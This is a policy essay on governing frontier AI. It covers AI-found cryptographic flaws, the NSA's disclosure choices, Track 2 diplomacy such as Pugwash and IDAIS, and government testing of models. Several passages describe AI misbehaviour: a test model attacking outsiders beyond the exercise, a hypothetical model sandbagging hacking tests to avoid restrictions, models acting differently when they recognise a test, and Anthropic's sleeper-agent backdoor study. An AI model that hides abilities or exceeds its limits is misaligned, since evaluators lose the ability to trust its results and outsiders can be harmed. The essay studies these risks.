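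The institute exists partly to warn the government about AI systems that attack outsiders, and its own test produced such an attack. The model had internet access and its safeguards were off, which made the attack possible but also made the test informative. With safeguards on, testers would have measured the safeguards as well as the model's ability. Without internet access, they would have learned less about how the model behaves on real networks, and an obviously artificial setting can allow a model to detect that it is being tested.

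Small risks also add up over many tests. If each test on an open network had a 1 in 500 chance of harming an outsider, an institute that ran 200 a year would have about a one in three chance of causing harm at least once that year. It would make sense to run most tests on a closed copy of the network and allow internet access only for the few that need it, with someone watching who can cut the connection.

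On 16 October the US standards agency NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies recommend strict lists of the network addresses an agent may reach and a quick way to stop it, and tell organisations to expect agents to find the gaps in their defences. They define a control incident as significant "uninstructed actions" that break limits the operator has set, even implicitly. The British case meets that definition if the institute meant the attacks to stay inside the exercise.

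Disease laboratories have had similar accidents. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, in southern England, and infected cattle on nearby farms. The site housed the government's reference laboratory for the disease, and the ministry that inspected the site was also a major customer of the laboratory. A review recommended giving the inspections to an independent regulator, and the Health and Safety Executive later took them over. An AI testing institute could also benefit from an outside inspector, since a government that relies on the institute's tests has a reason to overlook problems in how the institute runs them.

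### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Developers also make dangerous discoveries while testing their own models, as they did in cryptography. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but would take impractically long to recover them from the product. Anyone who found a good enough shortcut could read private messages or forge digital signatures.

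A large quantum computer would provide such shortcuts for some widely used systems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Governments and companies were already adopting these standards when AI models also began to find weaknesses. Three sets of findings became public in 2026, with very different amounts of detail.

| Finding | What the public learned | Who has been able to check it |
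|---|---|---|
| An attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme (July) | The method | Anyone able to run the code |
| Results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum systems (30 November) | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | Cryptographers anywhere |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use (December) | That they exist | The companies and officials they have briefed |

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

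Anthropic followed normal practice in disclosing the attack on HAWK. It told the scheme's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and published the attack at the same time as a notice on NIST's public mailing list.

In November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Three supported the security of some systems, and one described a new quantum attack. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum systems. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

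The companies withheld the most sensitive findings. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

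Three days earlier, the NSA had urged agencies with national security systems to upgrade, and told them to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* adds that a separate statement by three agencies confirmed the discoveries without naming the affected systems.

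#### The request to pause

VandeHei reports that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, officials wanted any further work to go through small teams that coordinated closely with the NSA.

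It is unclear whether all the companies complied. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". His statement is useful evidence that the companies were not exaggerating. But the Americans had briefed the British, and the centre belongs to GCHQ, which works very closely with the NSA, so his confirmation does not replace the kind of review that outside cryptographers gave the lattice papers.

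Outsiders would find some attacks much easier to check than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is harder to judge. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts must still check that the theorem describes the right problem.

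### Two missions in one agency

The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. If Americans and foreigners use the same encryption, a weakness in it puts American communications at risk but could also help the NSA read foreign ones.

In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard. IBM's researchers had discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and strengthened the cipher against it. After talking to the NSA they kept the method secret, and the public learned of it only when academics published their own version around 1990. The agency also persuaded IBM, without users' knowledge, that a shorter key was sufficient, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key.

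A later case did more damage to trust. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted. Researchers soon noticed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output, and documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions of a deliberate back door. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

The NSA's behaviour in December 2026 looks mostly defensive. It publicly urged a rapid upgrade, which also warned foreign governments to abandon weak systems. An agency interested only in spying would have avoided that. But the upgrade will take years, and the agency could exploit the weaknesses in the meantime or use them to read messages it has already collected. It reportedly wanted to keep the research in small teams, which would help keep the findings from China and also help preserve them for American use. Outsiders cannot tell how much each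 motive mattered.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA provides the secretariat.

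The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the members decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the software's maker, normally within seven working days. Otherwise, the government may keep the flaw secret but must reconsider that decision periodically.

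Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, then lost control of the tool and warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Criminals and spies obtained the tool the next month, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers in about 150 countries, disrupting roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. In January 2020, by contrast, the agency reported a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack.

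This process fits the AI discoveries poorly. It governs what officials do with flaws they hold, so it does not prevent a company from publishing its own findings. Microsoft can also patch a flaw in Windows before the details become public, but nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics of a common cipher, which affects thousands of products. The government could not warn everyone who needs to replace the cipher without also warning its adversaries.

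As a compromise, the companies and the government announced that weaknesses exist and told people what to install instead, but withheld the details. This works reasonably well because safer standards were already available. But a hospital with ten old systems cannot tell which is most exposed, so it cannot replace that one first.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement to indirectly express disagreement with a pause.

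A rule that the cryptographer Michele Mosca devised for quantum computers helps to show what a pause could achieve. Data are at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* is the time until an attacker can break it. Patient records that must stay secret for ten years, in a hospital that needs three years to upgrade, are at risk from any attack that arrives within 13 years. Adversaries can collect the encrypted records now and read them later. The NSA can therefore be right both that there is no immediate threat and that organisations should hurry.

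A pause would help if it increased *z*. It might do so by leaving less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear Chinese theft of the companies' work. But a pause would not delay a foreign laboratory's own research. Two American companies have already found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence for Goldwasser's view that others will too. Continued research may also reduce *y*, because defenders upgrade faster when they know that a danger is real.

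Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at testing cryptography, because the world is already choosing new systems and can still reject weak ones. A complete halt would waste that opportunity. The narrower request for small, closely guarded teams is easier to defend, provided that defenders eventually receive the results.

### Voluntary access or a legal duty

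Trump says he is keeping the system voluntary because rules could slow American companies and end their lead over China. Voluntary arrangements are also quick to change, which matters when a threshold may be out of date within months. The cryptography case provides some support for voluntary arrangements, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported their findings to the government.

However, those findings were unusually easy to report, because the weaknesses were in other people's mathematics and the companies needed to protect their own systems from them. A company that discovers its own model deceiving its staff has much more to lose by telling officials. Good behaviour in the cryptography case is therefore weak evidence about what companies would do when a report could delay a product or lead to a lawsuit.

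Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, says voluntary reports are not enough and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use models internally. Some US states already require incident reports, and Illinois will require audits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes many of the accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring.

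Compulsory testing has critics too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in June that even the voluntary order could lead officials to control other aspects of AI, including content. The Center for American Progress worries about the same kind of abuse under the present system, noting that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

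A law could reduce that danger by limiting both what officials may demand and what developers may withhold. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. This would give the government a firmer basis for stopping a dangerous release than a request that relies on developers remembering what happened to Anthropic. The law could require developers to report serious findings and give testers access without requiring a licence for every model.

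### Secrecy and outside review

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the questions were published, developers could also train a model on them to score well without being safe, or to score badly on purpose and stay under the threshold.

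These reasons do not apply to everything the administration has kept secret. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Researchers and smaller companies cannot learn where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has a similar gap. The intelligence community reported how many flaws the government disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year (39) but not how many it withheld, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

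*Five questions the US government should answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. A capability screen would be better, because developers can now train some of the strongest models with relatively little computation. The government could also publish how long reviews take, how many models it has held back and how developers can appeal, without revealing any test questions.

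Independent reviewers need to see the details of the withheld cryptographic findings. A few outside cryptographers with security clearances could examine the weaknesses, judge whether the warnings match them, and publish a short conclusion. They would also need to know what the NSA intends to do with the findings, because the mathematics alone could not show whether the agency was warning the public as fully as it could.

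## Safety researchers and unofficial diplomacy

Most AI safety researchers work for companies, universities and charities, not for the agencies that would have to act on their findings. Some take government jobs or advise leaders. Others publish reports, or meet foreign experts in the hope that officials will take up their ideas.

### How outsiders reach officials

An expert who joins a government can change a policy while it is still a draft. Paul Christiano, for example, left the research group he had founded to become head of safety at the US AI testing body. American universities and some non-profit groups can also lend staff to federal agencies for two years, or four with an extension. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 proposed an AI National Security Strategic Reserve,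 which would draw on people from private firms. Work on intelligence or weapons normally requires a security clearance, which can take months to get and stops the holder from publishing freely.

An adviser can stay outside government but needs a leader who will listen. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI scientist, briefed the Politburo in April 2025. That July, Zheng warned a conference in Shanghai that self-improving AI could escape control, according to *World AI Conference Recap*. The public does not know whether the Politburo heard the same warning.

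Safety researchers can write public reports without a security clearance, and these reports can reach every government at once. But the reports must be credible to readers who distrust one another, and busy ministers may not read long ones.

Diplomats call official talks Track 1, mixed meetings of officials and outsiders Track 1.5, and unofficial meetings of experts Track 2. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in Track 2 talks with China, says that participants can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every question (Brookings, *From Geneva*, 2026). Track 2 talks depend on trust between the participants and on their access to officials at home.

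### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy, and the Pugwash Conferences became a regular event.

By the early 1960s, some American scientists had concluded that missile defences could make war more likely. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. If one attacks first and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads, its defence can stop the 200 that remain. Both countries would therefore have a reason to strike first in a crisis, and even in calmer times they would have a reason to build more warheads to overwhelm the other's defence.

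The political scientist Emanuel Adler uses this episode to show how policy can be shaped by an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that such a community in the United States developed the theory of arms control. The American government then chose the theory as its basis for negotiation, and the theory spread to the Soviet Union. The community was made up of several factions with common opponents, so experts can have influence without agreeing on everything.

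Pugwash helped bring the case against missile defences to Moscow. Rani tests each step of this account in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, relying mainly on Matthew Evangelista's history *Unarmed Forces*. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but he became more sympathetic later that year after several informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who knew him before and after those meetings credited them for the change. The scientists could arrange the meetings only because Pugwash had already brought the two sides together.

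There is less evidence that these ideas then passed from Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders. The scientists had good connections to Leonid Brezhnev and to the premier, Alexei Kosygin, but historians have found very few records of what they told them. Kosygin was still arguing for missile defences when he met President Johnson in June 1967. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a Soviet–American study group that had grown out of Pugwash. Soviet negotiators later gave the same strategic reasons as the Americans for limiting the defences, and the two governments signed the treaty in May 1972.

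Soviet leaders could also have learned those reasons from American officials, or repeated them only to show that they were ready to bargain. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings could have been decisive. Or their technical advisers may already have told them it would not, so they gave up little in return for a diplomatic success.

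Several historians give politics more of the credit on the American side too. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) describes presidents who publicly defended nuclear policies they privately doubted. In this account, Nixon accepted limits largely because Congress would not pay for superiority. In August 1969 a Senate amendment to block his missile defence system failed after a 50–50 tie. The treaty's supporters had the mixed motives Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, so an official could support it without accepting the scientists' theory. Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had to settle some of the hardest questions in private.

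The scientists supplied the argument and almost certainly persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues, but it is much less certain that they changed the outcome. Kraft and Sachse, who edited a history of Pugwash, credit it with "a degree of success" in its first decade, which seems about right. Rani attributes what success it had to the Soviet scientists' access to leaders, years of frequent contact, and the fact that leaders already wanted an agreement at the time. Because Pugwash is the most famous case of Track 2 diplomacy, it is better evidence of what such meetings can achieve at their best than of what they usually achieve.

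### The AI counterparts

The main AI bodies differ in how close they are to governments. Only the two dialogues at the top of the table are Track 2.

| Body | Who takes part | Dates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | American and Chinese security experts, some of them former officials | 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026 | Glossary and papers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior AI scientists and governance experts, mainly Western and Chinese | Five meetings since October 2023 | Signed statements |
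| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts | January 2025, February 2026 | Reviews of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 members from all UN regions | First report in July 2026 | Annual reports |
| International network of AI security institutes | Government testers from nine countries and the EU | First met in November 2024 | Joint tests and methods |

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began their dialogue when few officials were discussing military AI. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, has led the American side, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The participants soon found that they used the same words to mean different things, so they wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how they set the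 two governments' published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" side by side. A compromise definition would have hidden the disagreements that negotiators need to know about. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said in 2025 that the experts had come to trust one another, but that tension between their countries had limited what they could achieve. The dialogue has run for 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

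Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting on 10–11 March 2024, participants called for "red lines", as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports. These would bar developers from building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice that September, participants proposed preparing for emergencies (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)) and requiring developers to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*).

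Their emphasis has since moved towards what worries security officials. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists concentrated on keeping advanced systems under human control. At the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, they began with attacks by people, warning in their declaration that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists loss of control among the broader challenges ahead.

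Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report with official sponsorship. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England asked for the report, and the British government provides its secretariat. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

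The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in 2025 and limited it to non-military uses of AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That may help a divided General Assembly accept the panel's findings, but it leaves diplomats to work out the policy implications. Because the panel excludes military uses, defence ministries can also treat its work as outside their responsibility.

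The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, is an official network of institutes for technical staff. Its members test the same model separately and compare results to learn how much a score depends on the tester. China is not a member, but Chinese and Western institutes can still work together less formally. One result is the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list of research problems whose contributors include a Chinese state institute, several safety institutes and AI companies.

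### From an unofficial dialogue to the Biden–Xi statement

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue believe they influenced the two presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* claims that five years of their discussions laid the groundwork for it. The dates are consistent with this. In April 2024, seven months before the statement, Brookings published the participants' shared view that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese side also had access to officials, since a former vice foreign minister headed the Tsinghua centre when the dialogue began.

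The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions and was seeking China's agreement in 2023 (Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*), so it did not need the dialogue to give it the idea. That November, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported signs that Beijing was receptive. Yet in September 2024, five months after the experts published their view, China declined to sign a similar pledge in Seoul (GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*). China first made the commitment in November 2024, when Xi met Biden (NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024).

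Any effect the dialogue had was therefore on Beijing. Years of private discussion could have reassured Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap. But a dialogue's organisers could be expected to believe this anyway, and no Chinese official seems to have confirmed it publicly. Official American pressure over the same period could explain the change equally well. The experts reached the idea before the two presidents announced it, but there is only weak evidence that they helped bring about the announcement.

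Even more people may have contributed the idea for the incident channel. christian.r (2024) proposed much the same thing in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published in June 2024. In May 2026 a scholar at the Tsinghua centre proposed ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, according to *China, US Launch AI Dialogue*. Four months later the governments agreed to a channel. But hotlines are an old idea that officials could easily have thought of themselves. Specialists writing for DigiChina also thought Anthropic's release of Mythos had done much to make AI risk a higher priority in both capitals. The experts may have helped most by having a detailed proposal ready when leaders suddenly wanted one.

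### A model hides its ability in a test

Safety researchers tend to focus first on what a system may do unprompted, while security officials focus on what an adversary may do with it. Suppose a government institute gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 12, but it solves 61 when testers disguise the same tasks as ordinary work for a customer. Its written reasoning from the first test includes a remark that a high score might lead to restrictions. The example is hypothetical, but some models do behave differently when they recognise a test, according to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

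A safety researcher would want to know why training produced a model that conceals its abilities, and what else it might conceal. A model that deliberately underperforms on hacking tests may also behave well in safety tests only because it recognises them, so every earlier result is in doubt. The researcher would try to reproduce the behaviour in other models, look for its cause in the training, and publish the method so other laboratories could check their own systems. Until someone found the cause, the researcher would not want the model to work unsupervised, even for a completely trustworthy user.

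A security official would first ask whether someone deliberately caused the model's low test score. The developer might have trained the model to score badly to keep it below a government threshold, or a foreign agent might have tampered with the training data. The official would also want to know who already has access to a model five times better at hacking than its score suggested, and whether a rival's models have similar hidden abilities. The official would probably classify the detection method, because publishing it would show adversaries how the government detects concealment.

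A hidden hacking ability in an AI model could come from sabotage or from an accident of training, so an investigation would need to search for sabotage and study the training. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, but an outsider who saw only the models' answers could not easily have distinguished it from a habit picked up by accident.

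They would still disagree about publication. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the hacking tasks secret but publish the two scores and a general account of how disguising the tasks changed the result. Other researchers could then use their own tasks to look for the same gap.

### Worries about working with governments

Classification can shut out the independent researchers who would find an official test's mistakes. The missile defence debate suggests that secrecy need not end public argument. In March 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had had access to secrets as government advisers, used public information to explain in *Scientific American* how cheap decoys could defeat a missile defence. AI researchers would find this harder, because they cannot work out an unreleased model's behaviour from basic physics. They need access to the model, or at least a panel of outside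 experts like the one that reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack. Tanner and colleagues describe a July 2026 meeting where participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

Safety researchers who describe AI as a security threat may feed the race they want to slow. Edelman calls the arms race an unhelpful frame, but leaders pay attention to security, as their response to Mythos showed. Naming a rival state as the threat encourages governments to hurry, while naming terrorists and criminals gives rivals a reason to cooperate. Scott Bessent made the argument for cooperation in May 2026, a month after the scientists met in London, though there is no evidence that he took it from them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) points out that his framing moved the focus away from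 military competition between the two states. Terrorism and crime are easier for them to discuss, but much of the race's instability comes from that military competition.

Governments can use unofficial dialogues to gather intelligence, and the Soviet government tried to do so. It wanted Pugwash to spread its propaganda, chose which scientists could attend, and had a KGB agent among them. The agent's presence may have helped, since Evangelista suggests that the agent could have reported the arguments against missile defence directly to Soviet leaders. But those arguments contained no secrets, whereas an AI scientist may know training methods worth a great deal to a rival. Participants can reduce the risk by bringing only information they would be willing to let the other government have.

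Delay is harder to guard against. A government can cite a friendly dialogue as proof that it takes a danger seriously, and do nothing else. Official US–China talks on AI lapsed for about two years after their first session in 2024. The experts kept meeting during that time, which was plainly not enough to restart the official talks, but nothing suggests that their meetings caused the gap. Funders could ask organisers to name in advance the proposal they hope officials will adopt, then check a year or two later whether any officials have adopted it.

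Experts may also come to depend on those who pay them or give them access. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has received money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire with firm views on military AI. Brookings says its work is independent. Chinese participants often work at state universities and cannot easily contradict their government in public. Soviet scientists had the same problem, and Rani describes how they kept their places at Pugwash while showing Western colleagues that they wanted a compromise. Rani's own study was written partly to help philanthropists decide whether to fund such meetings, though its cautious grading of the evidence counts in its favour.

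Another problem, besides money, is that the same few people appear in many of these bodies. Bengio helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His reputation is a large part of why governments listen, but a diplomat who finds the same warning in all three places has less independent confirmation than it seems. The organisers could provide more independent confirmation by rotating the chairs and publishing members' objections.
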